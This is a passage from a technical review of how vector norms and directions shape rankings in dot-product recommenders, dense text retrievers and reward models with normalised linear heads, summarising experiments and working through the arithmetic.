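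The gains were larger with sampled softmax, for two likely reasons. Kim and colleagues computed that loss from cosines, so ranking by cosine also restored the rule the model had trained with. They also found that under BPR, popular items had high cosines even with users who had no interest in them, which normalising cannot correct. (Cosines taken from a model trained on dot products can be partly arbitrary as well.)

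Zhu and colleagues intervene earlier, in the training data. They divide the weight of each interaction by an estimate of how likely the user was to come across the item, so a popular item gets many small pulls instead of many full-sized ones. The estimates for rare items are unreliable and can produce extreme weights, so their method smooths them and phases in the reweighting during training.

### When negatives follow popularity

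The discussion of BPR so far assumed uniform negatives, but many large systems use in-batch negatives. Each user in a batch has one chosen item, and the items chosen by the other users serve as negatives, so a popular item appears as a negative in proportion to its popularity. In the earlier example, with one negative per interaction, the item with 2,000 interactions would get about 2,000 pushes to match its 2,000 pulls, and the item with 5 would get about 5, leaving neither with a surplus along the average user direction.

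Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, works out what scores each kind of training aims at. With a full softmax, which compares the chosen item with every other item, the best possible score for user u and item i is

log p(i|u) = log [p(i|u) / p(i)] + log p(i)

plus a constant for each user, which does not affect the ranking. The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely this user is to choose the item than people in general. The second is the logarithm of the item's popularity, and it is the same for every user. When negatives follow popularity, the best possible score contains only the first term. For a retriever trained this way, the corresponding score is log p(d|q)/p(d), for a document d and a query q.

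The two targets can rank items in opposite orders. Suppose 1% of all choices go to a blockbuster and 0.01% to a niche film, but a particular user chooses them with probabilities of 2% and 0.1%. The full softmax puts the blockbuster ahead by log 20, or 3.0, because this user is 20 times as likely to choose it. In-batch negatives put the niche film ahead by log 5, or 1.6, because the user is ten times as likely as average to choose it, but only twice as likely as average to choose the blockbuster.

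A developer who wants to predict choices will consider the second ranking a mistake. *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (2025) describes the usual remedy, the logQ correction, which subtracts the logarithm of each item's probability of appearing in the batch from its score during training. Training then moves the adjusted scores toward the mutual information, so the unadjusted scores, which the system uses for recommendations, have to include log popularity again. The paper also identifies an error in the standard derivation, which treats the chosen item as a random draw although it is always present. A refined formula gave better results on public and proprietary data.

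Cheng tested the popularity term on shopping logs from Alibaba with 20,000 items. Both versions of the model kept every vector at norm 1 and used a full softmax. One had to learn popularity through its vectors, while the other received log popularity as a separate number. In the first, 1.9% of the variation in scores was a popularity effect common to all users. Supplying popularity separately removed 98.6% of that effect but made predictions slightly worse. Because all items had the same norm, the effect lay entirely in the angles between vectors. It was small, but the data were only mildly skewed, with the top 1% of items receiving 5% of the views.

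The softmax target determines the scores but not the norms. A model without a bias term for each item needs a direction shared by all users to give them the same popularity term. Popular items lie on one side of this direction and rare items may lie on the other, so either group could have large norms. In Cheng's data, the most viewed item had 290 views, the median item 18 and the least viewed 11. The natural log of views is therefore 2.8 above the median for the most viewed item and only 0.5 below it for the least viewed. If the median item were near zero along the shared direction, popular items would have the larger components.

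### Which losses produce the bias

| Training | What it does to frequent items |
|---|---|
| BPR with uniform negatives | Pulls them towards the average user and usually gives them larger norms |
| Full softmax | Adds log popularity to their scores, through norm, angle or both |
| In-batch negatives, no correction | Removes log popularity from the target score |
| In-batch negatives with logQ | Puts log popularity back |
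| Cosine loss | Can enlarge their norms, which matters only if the system later ranks by dot product |

The loss alone does not determine whether popular items acquire larger norms, as the sampled-softmax models of Kim and colleagues show. These models drew their negatives from other users' choices, so the target score should have discounted popular items. Yet norm and popularity had a correlation of 0.84 on MovieLens-10M, higher than under BPR. The cosine loss did not constrain the norms, and scoring with the dot product then reintroduced a preference for popular items that the loss did not encourage. LightGCN's blending of neighbouring vectors may have contributed, since Loveland and colleagues note that it encodes popularity in the norms whatever the loss.

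All these models store a separate vector for each item, and training moves that vector directly only when the item appears in an interaction or is used as a negative example. A text encoder computes every vector with the same weights, so training on one text moves the vectors of all the others. When Atamaniuk passed item vectors through a shared two-layer network, only about a fifth of the movements were within 10 degrees of a right angle to the vector, and updates no longer had to increase the norm.

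## What the norm of a document encodes in text retrieval

The norm a text encoder gives a document depends on the document's text. If a large norm is a sign of relevance, ranking by dot product should help. But a large norm could also reflect an unwanted property, such as the length of the text or the fame of its subject. Feng and Watanabe tested in detail whether document norms help retrieval, and several other studies are relevant to the unwanted effects.

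### Four scores and a learned one

Feng and Watanabe trained retrievers with each of their four scoring rules:

| Score | Formula | Norm that can change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | cos θ | none |
| Dot product | ‖q‖ ‖d‖ cos θ | document |
| Query-normalised | ‖d‖ cos θ | document |
| Document-normalised | ‖q‖ cos θ | none |

Scores with the same entry in the last column rank the same vectors in the same order, so any difference in performance between models that use them must come from training.

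A fifth variant learns how much to normalise the query and the document. Its score is ‖q‖^(1−a) ‖d‖^(1−b) cos θ, where a and b are trained exponents between 0 and 1 that both start at 0.5. In most runs they ended between 0.499 and 0.503. The learning rate was so low that they could have moved by only about 0.01 or 0.02 during a run, so in practice this variant is a fixed compromise between the dot product and cosine. It multiplies the score by the square root of the document norm, as Google's α = 0.5 does.

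Feng and Watanabe trained each of four encoders on 82,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web-search queries with relevant passages. Contriever had already had contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. E5 had too, but with a final layer that sets every norm to 1. RetroMAE had been trained to reconstruct text with missing words. Qwen3-0.6B-Base is a general language model with no retrieval training. The loss, InfoNCE, multiplies every score by a constant, the loss scale, and takes a softmax over the relevant document and a group of negatives. The loss scale was 20 in the main experiments.

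TREC-DL tests the models on 97 further queries over MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. The other tests use unfamiliar material. BEIR has 14 datasets from fields such as fact-checking and finance, BRIGHT has 12 that require some reasoning to find the right document, and four "multi-hop" datasets contain questions that take several steps to answer. NDCG@10 measures performance from 0 to 100, with higher scores when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

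| Encoder and test | Cosine | Dot product | Query-normalised | Document-normalised | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, TREC-DL | 57.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 58.2 |
| Contriever, BEIR | 41.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| Contriever, BRIGHT | 7.4 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| Contriever, multi-hop | 51.4 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| RetroMAE, TREC-DL | 56.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 60.1 |
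| RetroMAE, BEIR | 38.3 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| RetroMAE, BRIGHT | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| RetroMAE, multi-hop | 50.7 | 52.9 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

Cosine had the lowest score in every row except Contriever's on TREC-DL. It also did worst on question answering. When a language model answered TriviaQA questions from Contriever's top five documents, 32.3% of its answers were exactly right with cosine, 39.0% with the dot product and 40.2% with the query-normalised score.

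However, much of the improvement over cosine does not come from document norms. On the multi-hop questions, Contriever scored 51.4 with cosine, 58.2 with the dot product and 57.5 with the document-normalised score, which ignores document norms when ranking. With RetroMAE, the document-normalised score beat both of the scores that use document norms on all four tests.

### How the query's norm affects training

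Under the document-normalised score, the softmax's inputs are (loss scale) × ‖q‖ × cos θ, so the query's norm multiplies the loss scale for that query, which changes the loss but not the ranking. Suppose the relevant document has a cosine of 0.8 and its only competitor 0.7. With a loss scale of 20, the relevant document gets a probability of 73% if the query's norm is 0.5, 88% if it is 1, and 98% if it is 2.

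The gradient that pulls the relevant document towards the query is proportional to ‖q‖(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to that document. When the ranking is right, as in this example, doubling the query's norm from 1 to 2 reduces the gradient from 2.4 to 0.7. If the two cosines were swapped, doubling the norm would raise the gradient from 17.6 to 39.3. A larger query norm therefore makes training concentrate on ranking mistakes. The model can also lower its loss by giving large norms to queries for which it already ranks the documents correctly.

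Cosine training lacks this freedom, but a developer can raise the loss scale for all queries at once. Feng and Watanabe tried this with Contriever:

| Score and loss scale | BEIR | BRIGHT | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, 20 | 40.4 | 7.1 | 50.4 |
| Cosine, 40 | 42.8 | 9.5 | 57.9 |
| Document-normalised, 20 | 42.6 | 9.9 | 57.7 |
| Query-normalised, 20 | 44.1 | 13.0 | 57.2 |
| Query-normalised, 40 | 43.7 | 12.5 | 58.3 |

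Doubling the loss scale from 20 to 40 gave cosine almost the same results as letting the query norm vary. The main experiments used 20 on the grounds that cosine did best at that scale, but this was true only on TREC-DL. At 40, the query-normalised score led cosine by 0.9 points on BEIR, 0.4 on the multi-hop questions and 3.0 on BRIGHT, so BRIGHT is the main evidence that document norms themselves help.

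Feng and Watanabe also propose a way to choose before training which side to normalise. For each option they compute a condition number, the ratio of the loss's greatest to least sensitivity across directions, and choose the option with the lower one. The rule picked the better option for all three encoders they tried, but choosing at random would do that one time in eight. The condition numbers were also close. For Contriever, their base-10 logarithms were 3.83 and 3.84.

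### Whether relevant documents have larger norms

Ranking by document norm should help most when relevant documents have larger norms than irrelevant ones. To measure this, Feng and Watanabe use Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

d = (mean norm of relevant documents − mean norm of irrelevant ones) / pooled standard deviation

If norms are normally distributed, a relevant document has a larger norm than an irrelevant one in 76% of pairs when d = 1 and in 50% when d = 0. For Contriever with query-normalised training, d averaged about 1 on BRIGHT, 0 on BEIR and −0.1 on TREC-DL. This matches the results above, where document norms made a clear difference only on BRIGHT. Across individual datasets, the correlation between d and the percentage gain over cosine was 0.57 for Contriever and 0.68 for RetroMAE.

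Those correlations mean that d accounts for about a third of the variation in gains for Contriever and a little under half for RetroMAE. The RetroMAE figure excludes Pony, a BRIGHT dataset on which the score rose by 513% although d was −0.69. That percentage is large because the score started very low, rising from 0.6 to 3.5. Feng and Watanabe recommend d as a quick check before committing to query-normalised training, but they computed these values from models already trained that way. For Contriever trained with cosine, d on BRIGHT was only 0.36, so a check made beforehand might miss much of the benefit.

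Ranking with the same vectors, with and without document norms, gives more direct evidence. Contriever with query-normalised training averaged 33.4 with the norms and 27.3 with angles alone, so the norms in this model clearly contain information about relevance. A model trained without norms might still have encoded some of that information in its angles.

It is less clear what the norms represent. Feng and Watanabe hypothesize that detailed, specific documents get larger norms than short, generic ones. In MS MARCO the relevant passage is often a short answer, which would explain the slightly negative d on TREC-DL. This hypothesis is hard to distinguish from the simpler one that norm increases with length.

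### When dot-product training fails

The other two encoders did far worse with the dot product than with cosine:

| Encoder and test | Cosine | Dot product | Query-normalised | Document-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, TREC-DL | 54.4 | 14.9 | 53.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3, BEIR | 42.6 | 15.4 | 29.7 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3, BRIGHT | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| E5, TREC-DL | 63.1 | 25.4 | 11.6 | 54.6 |
| E5, BEIR | 45.6 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 24.7 |
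| E5, BRIGHT | 8.9 | 1.3 | 11.5 | 3.4 |

Even with more training data (503,000 examples), Qwen3 scored only 24.9 on TREC-DL with the dot product, compared with 58.3 with cosine and 60.6 with the document-normalised score. Relevant documents had slightly larger norms than irrelevant ones on most datasets, so this difference alone is not enough to make ranking by norm worthwhile. Feng and Watanabe attribute the failure to Qwen3's lack of earlier retrieval training. Contriever's architecture, trained from random weights, also scored lower with the dot product (24.6) than with cosine (38.3).

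For E5, Feng and Watanabe had to remove the layer that fixes the norms, which the model had relied on throughout its earlier training. They checked progress during training on a small collection of about 10,000 passages, each relevant to some query, where E5 scored 94.4 with the dot product and 94.0 with cosine. The dot-product model fell far behind only when searching millions of passages. A few irrelevant documents with very large norms could explain this. They would be missing from the small collection but would take the top places for many queries in the full one, just as large-norm items filled more of the top ten in larger samples of a recommender's catalogue. The same explanation could also apply to Qwen3 on BRIGHT, where almost no relevant documents appeared even in the top 100.

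When the small collection was ranked by cosine instead, the dot-product version of E5 scored only 22.7. Feng and Watanabe's conclusion that the model relied on norm alone can't be right, because norm alone would put the documents in the same order for every query and could not produce a score of 94.4. The document vectors may have shared a large component, which would distort the cosines but not the dot-product ranking.

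### Sentence pairs, pictures and films

Feng and Watanabe argue that norms help only when the two sides of a comparison have different roles, as a query and a document do. They call a task functionally symmetric if training and evaluation treat the two sides as interchangeable, and predict that cosine will work best on such tasks. In sentence similarity, for example, the score for sentences A and B should equal the score for B and A. Normalising only one of them breaks this rule unless both have the same norm.

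The results for sentence similarity fit the prediction. With Contriever, the rank correlation between the model's scores and human ratings was 0.788 for cosine and 0.784 for the dot product, but 0.413 and 0.371 when only one sentence was normalised. The drop may be this large partly because of how the scores were scaled. Training multiplied dot products by 0.01 to match the ratings' range of 0 to 1. If the one-sided scores used the same factor, typical norms of 10 to 30 would have capped them at 0.1 to 0.3.

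CLIP, which matches images with captions, is trained in both directions. In the standard version, matching and non-matching images had almost identical norms, and ranking by dot product instead of cosine reduced the share of captions for which the right image came first from 30.5% to 25.8%. When Feng and Watanabe trained small versions only from captions to images and normalised only the captions, d for images rose to 2.1, and the dot product found the right image 23.4% of the time, compared with 17.6% for cosine. The norms now helped identify the right image, but the model was still worse than one trained in both directions with cosine, which reached 28.0%.

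For recommendation, they trained LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, where cosine is predicted to lose. It did lose at a loss scale of 30, with an NDCG@20 of 4.61 compared with 5.35 for the dot product. But at a scale of 10, cosine reached 5.46, and its difference from the best result for any score (5.50) was within the variation between runs. Cosine also tied with the best on the smaller MovieLens-100K once the scale was right. As with BEIR, most of the apparent advantage of using norms came from a loss scale that did not suit cosine.

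Ranking can still depend heavily on document norms if the model has learned to use them. In one run at a scale of 30, the dot-product version of LightGCN scored 5.36, but only 3.19 when the same vectors were ranked by cosine. This agrees with Atamaniuk's finding that the extra norm of popular items is useful on ordinary test data. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that normalising improved results on balanced test sets.

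### Text length

Dot-product retrievers have a reputation for returning long documents. Recent work shows that length also affects the angles between embeddings, so using cosine similarity does not remove its effect. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) compares the same online comments cut to different lengths. With BGE, a widely used sentence encoder, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the cuts got longer. Longer comments also lay closer to the average direction of the whole collection, and this closeness had a correlation with the logarithm of length of 0.60 for BGE and 0.52 for DeBERTa, a general language model.

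Many encoders compute a text's vector as the mean of its token vectors, which can give longer texts smaller norms and more similar directions. Suppose every token vector is the sum of a common part of norm 1 and an individual part of norm 2, and that the individual parts are at right angles to the common part and to each other. The mean of 10 such vectors has norm 1.18 and a cosine of 0.85 with the common part. The mean of 100 has norm 1.02 and a cosine of 0.98. If a retriever gives longer documents larger norms, something in the network other than averaging must be producing them.

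In this picture, the effect depends on how much new material a text adds, and *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) reports a similar result. The study built longer texts in three ways. Crowding was mildest when it repeated the same material, stronger when it joined consecutive pieces, and strongest when it joined random ones. The order was the same for all the encoders tested, on both technical articles and long narratives. The study concludes that changes of meaning within a text drive the crowding more than length does.

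Averaging can also penalise long documents under the dot product. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compares a query's score for a single sentence containing the answer with its score for the same sentence followed by the rest of the document. Retrievers gave higher scores to the sentence alone. In a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, the average score fell as documents got longer. The proposed explanation is dilution, which does not depend on comparing norms. For example, if the key sentence has a dot product of 1.0 with the query, the rest of the document has 0.2, and the sentence makes up a tenth of the text, the average vector scores 0.28.

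*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) concludes, by contrast, that the correlations between embedding dimensions and relative text length are too weak to affect cosine much. Across 368 dimensions, each measured over 4,410 examples, the correlations centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. But if the examples were independent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.015, so correlations of 0.2 are probably real. Weak correlations in hundreds of dimensions can also add up to a strong one along a single direction.

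*BEIR* (2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark, compared two copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained on MS MARCO with the same settings except for the scoring function. The cosine model favoured shorter documents on every dataset, while the dot-product model tended to return longer ones. In a collection of scientific publications, for example, the dot-product model mostly returned entries with an abstract. *BEIR* attributes the difference to the larger norms of longer documents. This is the only one of these length effects that a study attributes to norm. The comparison does not isolate norm as the cause, because the two models learned different angles as well as different norms.

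Cosine does not always lead to short results either. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) describes GTR, a family of cosine-trained models. Larger GTR models returned longer documents on six datasets. On one of these, a collection of arguments called Touché-2020, the largest model's results were on average twice as long as the smallest model's. TREC-COVID was the one exception, where the largest model returned much shorter documents. All the models used cosine, so the preferred length must also depend on model size and the data.

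### Frequent and rare entities

In retrieval, the closest equivalent to a popular item is a well-known entity, such as a famous person or company. Dense retrievers have trouble with obscure entities. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) calls these failures blind spots and proposes estimating the risk for each entity, then repairing the stored documents before any search. According to *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026), Yamada and colleagues found in 2025 that adding outside knowledge about entities improved retrieval for the less frequent ones. That suggests the encoders lack information about rare entities, which would make the direction of their vectors less accurate regardless of their norms.

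*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino et al., 2021) tested retrievers on simple factual questions about entities, sorted into eight groups by the number of Wikipedia links to the entity. Dense passage retrieval, which uses the plain dot product, did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse on rarer ones. BM25, an older formula that matches words, was less sensitive to frequency. The dense retriever also did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions than on randomly chosen ones. Sciavolino and colleagues infer that its vectors represent common and previously seen entities better, an explanation that does not involve norm.

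A norm effect remains possible. If passages about famous subjects had large norms, they would outrank the right passage on questions about obscure subjects with similar names. *Automatic Creation of Named Entity Recognition Datasets by Querying Phrase Representations* (2022) reports that Chen and colleagues observed errors of this kind in 2021, with retrievers returning documents about the company Apple for questions about a British rock band of the same name. But the question's vector may have pointed towards the company, in which case cosine would make the same mistake.

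Feng and Watanabe didn't study entities, but their figures offer a hint. Contriever's highest values of d on BEIR were 1.12 on FEVER and 1.01 on Climate-FEVER, two fact-checking datasets that search about 5.4 million Wikipedia pages. Each relevant page there matches an average of 5.3 claims in FEVER and 3.5 in Climate-FEVER, compared with only about one query in most of the other datasets. So in Contriever, pages that many queries need have larger norms than other pages, as popular films do in a recommender. Those pages may also be longer or more informative, and these figures can't show which explanation is right. With RetroMAE, d was −0.44 and −0.56 on the same two datasets, so the pattern doesn't hold for all text encoders.

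*Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) tests for advantages that a document has regardless of the query by training a linear classifier to separate relevant from irrelevant documents using only their stored vectors. If the classifier also works on new documents, the vectors encode how likely a document is to be relevant in general, which could raise some documents' scores on every search. But a linear classifier responds to both direction and norm, so finding out how much of this information is in the norm would require repeating the test on normalised vectors.

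## Reward models with a linear head: what final normalisation removes and what remains

A reward model that computes r = w·h + b resembles a retriever with one fixed query. If the norm of the hidden state h could vary freely, a response could receive a higher reward just by having a larger h. Most current reward models prevent this with a normalisation layer just before the head, which rescales h and turns the dot product into a cosine. Even with normalisation, training still depends on distances between hidden states.

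### How normalisation turns the dot product into a cosine

Let z be the hidden state before the final normalisation and d its number of coordinates. The usual layer, RMSNorm, divides z by the root mean square of its coordinates, rms(z) = ‖z‖/√d. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain, which is the same for every text. Writing g for the vector of gains and ⊙ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication,

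h = g ⊙ z / rms(z)

Putting this into the reward gives w·h = √d (w⊙g)·z / ‖z‖. The dot product on the right equals ‖w⊙g‖ ‖z‖ cos(z, w⊙g), so ‖z‖ cancels and

r = √d ‖w⊙g‖ cos(z, w⊙g) + b

The reward is a cosine score multiplied by a fixed scale, plus a constant. If we use the vectors of the three responses from the first example as z, with every gain set to 1, b = 0 and w = (1, 0), the rewards are 1.13 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.71 for C. This matches their order by cosine, even though C's vector has twice the norm of A's.

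In a model with 4,096 coordinates, √d is 64. If ‖w⊙g‖ were 1, rewards would lie within 64 of b, and randomly oriented hidden states would have rewards with a standard deviation of 1. Training can enlarge w or g, but this changes the scale for all responses.

The norm of z cancels almost exactly. RMSNorm adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, and the code in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) sets it to 10⁻⁶. This constant would affect the reward only if the coordinates of z were around a thousandth in size. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced the method, proves that rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average coordinate from z before rescaling. This changes which vector the cosine compares with the head, but that vector's norm still cancels.

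The norm of h can vary with the direction of z, but not with the norm of z. With gains of 1 and 3, z = (1, 0) gives an h of norm 1.41, while z = (0, 1) gives one of norm 4.24. Multiplying either z by ten leaves h unchanged. A researcher who measured only h might see its norm vary widely and conclude that the reward model favours large vectors, when the variation comes from the direction of z.

Normalisation removes the effect of scaling the whole of z, but adding a component to z can still change the reward. Suppose z has a component of 3 along w⊙g and 4 at right angles to it, so its cosine with w⊙g is 0.6. Doubling the first component raises the cosine to 0.83, while doubling only the second lowers it to 0.35. With a plain dot product, the second change would have no effect. Adding a component unrelated to the reward therefore moves the reward towards b, which lowers it for a good response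 and raises it for a bad one. If a prompt adds a large shared component to the hidden states of all its responses, their rewards will usually be closer together.

Yano and colleagues found that rewards often varied more among incorrect answers than among correct ones, which can affect which answer best-of-n selects. For a reward model with final normalisation and a linear head, the formula implies that this difference must come from the directions of the hidden states.

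### The architecture in practice

Nadaf gives the last step of a decoder-only reward model (one that reads text from left to right, as chatbots do) as w·LN(h_final) + b, where LN is the final normalisation. Nadaf tested the library on two such 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM.

Elsewhere Nadaf drops LN from the formula and treats it as absorbed into w. But w can absorb only the gains, not the division by rms(z), which differs for every response. The omission matters most for the library's central tool, which takes the dot product of w with the hidden state at each layer to find where a preference forms. In Skywork, the gap between the preferred and the other response first reached half its final value about 90% of the way through the network. If hidden states got larger with depth, that alone could make preferences seem to form late, but Nadaf reports that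 normalising at every layer makes little difference to this result.

Nadaf also splits the final hidden state into the contributions of 64 components, an attention part and a feed-forward part for each of 32 layers, and takes each one's dot product with w. The last feed-forward part ranked among the ten largest contributions in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each quality tested. Nadaf then swapped each component's output between the two responses and measured how far the reward moved. For a helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward part contributed 5.6 units of reward by dot product, but swapping the first feed-forward part had the largest effect, 30.3 units. Across three pairs in Skywork, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26, so a component's dot product with w poorly predicts how much it affects the reward. Nadaf's main explanation is that later parts of the network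 can compensate for each other.

Final normalisation also leaves biases in direction. Nadaf estimated directions in Skywork's hidden states for six qualities, including agreement, verbosity, confidence and hedging. Their cosines with w ranged from 0.25 to 0.34, while a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Adding the verbosity direction to the hidden state raised Skywork's reward by 0.91 per unit, while the same test slightly lowered ArmoRM's reward. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet in Skywork their directions had almost the same cosine with w (0.26 and 0.25), so the six directions probably share a component that isn't specific to any of these qualities.

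### Designs that the formula does not cover

Without final normalisation, the reward is a true dot product, so the norm of the hidden state can affect it.

Some models replace the linear head with a small network. The head in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), for example, multiplies h by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and takes the dot product of the result with a learned vector. If h has already been normalised, the reward still can't depend on ‖z‖, because h doesn't, but the reward is no longer a cosine. The output of the nonlinear function can vary in norm, and the final dot product scales with that norm, so a preference for large vectors could reappear at this layer. Linear heads remain common. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses one for its standard training methods and reports that a small network did not improve them.

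*You Only Judge Once* uses the hidden state at a response's last token, but also tests averaging the states over all its tokens. With a linear head, scoring the average of the normalised states gives the average of the tokens' separate rewards, each a cosine score with the same scale, so a token with a large z gets no extra weight. If the model averaged first and normalised afterwards, tokens with large z would dominate the average, although normalisation would still remove the norm of the average itself.

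ArmoRM has 19 heads, which score qualities such as helpfulness, and a separate network that sets their weights from the prompt. The weights are the same for every response to a prompt, so before a final correction step the 19 heads act as one combined head for that prompt. The combined head's norm can vary between prompts, so rewards may be more spread out on some prompts than on others.

### Norms and directions in biased judges

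If a model's scoring biases worked through the norm of the hidden state, edits that unfairly change a score should also change that norm. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested this in language-model judges, ordinary chatbots prompted to rate an answer from 1 to 10. Using 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, they changed how the answers were presented but not their content. One edit added a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Negative notes like this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ratings by 1.56 points on average.

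The edits barely changed the norms. At every layer below the one where the model reads out its rating, the average norm differed by less than 2% between edited and original answers, which was not statistically significant. At the readout layer, the difference was statistically significant but still small, at 3.5%. In a judge, making the final hidden state 3.5% larger would multiply the scores of all next tokens by 1.035 without changing the most likely rating. In a reward model without final normalisation, it would change a dot product of 5 by less than 0.2.

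The directions changed much more consistently. For each kind of edit, Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states of the answers whose ratings had moved with those of the originals. Five directions accounted for 84% to 89% of the variation in the differences between these hidden states. When they added a vector along the main direction for negative reviewer notes to the hidden states of unedited answers, the distribution of ratings moved by 3.4 points, compared with 0.3 for a random vector of the same norm. Subtracting the bias direction from edited answers moved their ratings back towards those of the originals.

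This is good but limited evidence that direction matters more than norm in these biases. The norm comparison uses averages, so increases for some answers could cancel decreases for others. Xu and colleagues used a test for independent groups although each edited answer had a matching original, which makes small but consistent differences harder to detect. They also studied prompted judges, which have no reward head and were not trained on pairs to produce a reward.

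### Does reward training spread out the norms?

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude that Bradley-Terry training makes the norms of hidden states vary too much, and that this is the main source of over-optimisation. They use that term for a reward model that keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new prompts or on responses from new models.

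In a model with final normalisation, this explanation can't work through the norm of z. The norm of h can still vary with the direction of z, but only between √d times the smallest absolute gain and √d times the largest. Wider variation in the norm of h could therefore come from uneven gains or changing directions. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages such changes because it keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, and the model can widen that gap by enlarging w⊙g or by turning the two hidden states further apart.

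Hong and colleagues' remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty that keeps the rewards in each training batch centred on zero and discourages extreme ones. For models with 8 billion parameters, they report a gain of more than 5% on difficult preference comparisons. A chatbot trained with the resulting reward model wrote answers 40% shorter and won 7% more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers. These gains don't show that norms caused the original problem, because a penalty on extreme rewards would also constrain the scale of the head and the directions of the hidden states.

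### How distance affects training

The clearest remaining effect of magnitude concerns the difference between two hidden states. With a linear head, the reward difference for a pair is Δr = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), and the loss is −log σ(Δr). Its gradient with respect to w is

−(1 − σ(Δr)) (h_chosen − h_rejected)

and the size of that gradient is

|σ(Δr) − 1| ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

The first factor is the prediction error, the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. The second is the representation distance, so two pairs with the same error can have very different effects on the head.

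Even when all hidden states have the same norm, the gradient on the linear head still depends on the distance between the two responses' hidden states. Two vectors of norm R at an angle θ are 2R sin(θ/2) apart. With R = 64, the distance is 5.6 at 5 degrees and 64 at 60 degrees. Suppose the model ranks the close pair wrongly, with Δr = −0.5, and the distant pair correctly, with Δr = 2. The errors are 0.62 and 0.12, and multiplying them by the distances gives gradients of size 3.5 and 7.6. The correctly ranked pair therefore moves the head more than twice as far as the wrongly ranked one.

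The effect on the rewards is even more uneven. Razin and colleagues show that if the hidden states stay fixed, one small training step changes the reward of any response, with hidden state h′, by

η (1 − σ(Δr)) h′·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate. Applied to the pair itself, this widens the gap between the two rewards in proportion to the squared distance. At the same error, a step on the distant pair in the example would widen its gap by about 130 times as much as a step on the close pair would widen that pair's gap.

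*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines this bias in full training, where the network below the head also changes. It proves that the size of the whole gradient is at most the prediction error times a multiple of the representation distance. The proof assumes that if two texts have similar hidden states, changing the network's weights affects those states similarly. Because this gives only an upper limit, the paper also reports the correlation between the distance and the factor that multiplies the error in the whole gradient. The correlation was 0.93 for Gemma 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 later.

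They also sorted pairs into groups with nearly equal prediction error. Within each group, gradients grew with distance, so large errors on distant pairs can't explain the pattern. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, the reasoning pairs had the smallest gradients on average and were the closest together. Safety pairs were much further apart, since they often compare a refusal with an answer to a harmful request.

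Many of the reasoning pairs contain a correct program and an almost identical wrong one. In one pair, both programs look for the largest prime factor of n by trying each possible factor j. The correct program checks whether j is prime, while the wrong one checks whether n is. The two programs differ by a single letter, so the model gives them very similar hidden states and learns little from the comparison.

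### Reweighting the pairs

Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / (‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant and μ is a running average of the distance. After each batch, the new μ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's average distance. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss simply by moving hidden states apart. At the head, the distance cancels and the gradient has size μ times the prediction error. If μ were 30 in the earlier example, the gradients would be 18.7 for the misranked close pair and 3.6 for the correctly ranked distant one.

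They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, making one pass over the data. Unified-Feedback combines several public sources, and Skywork is more carefully selected. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, where the average covers reasoning, safety and two categories of chat.

| Model and data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
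|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

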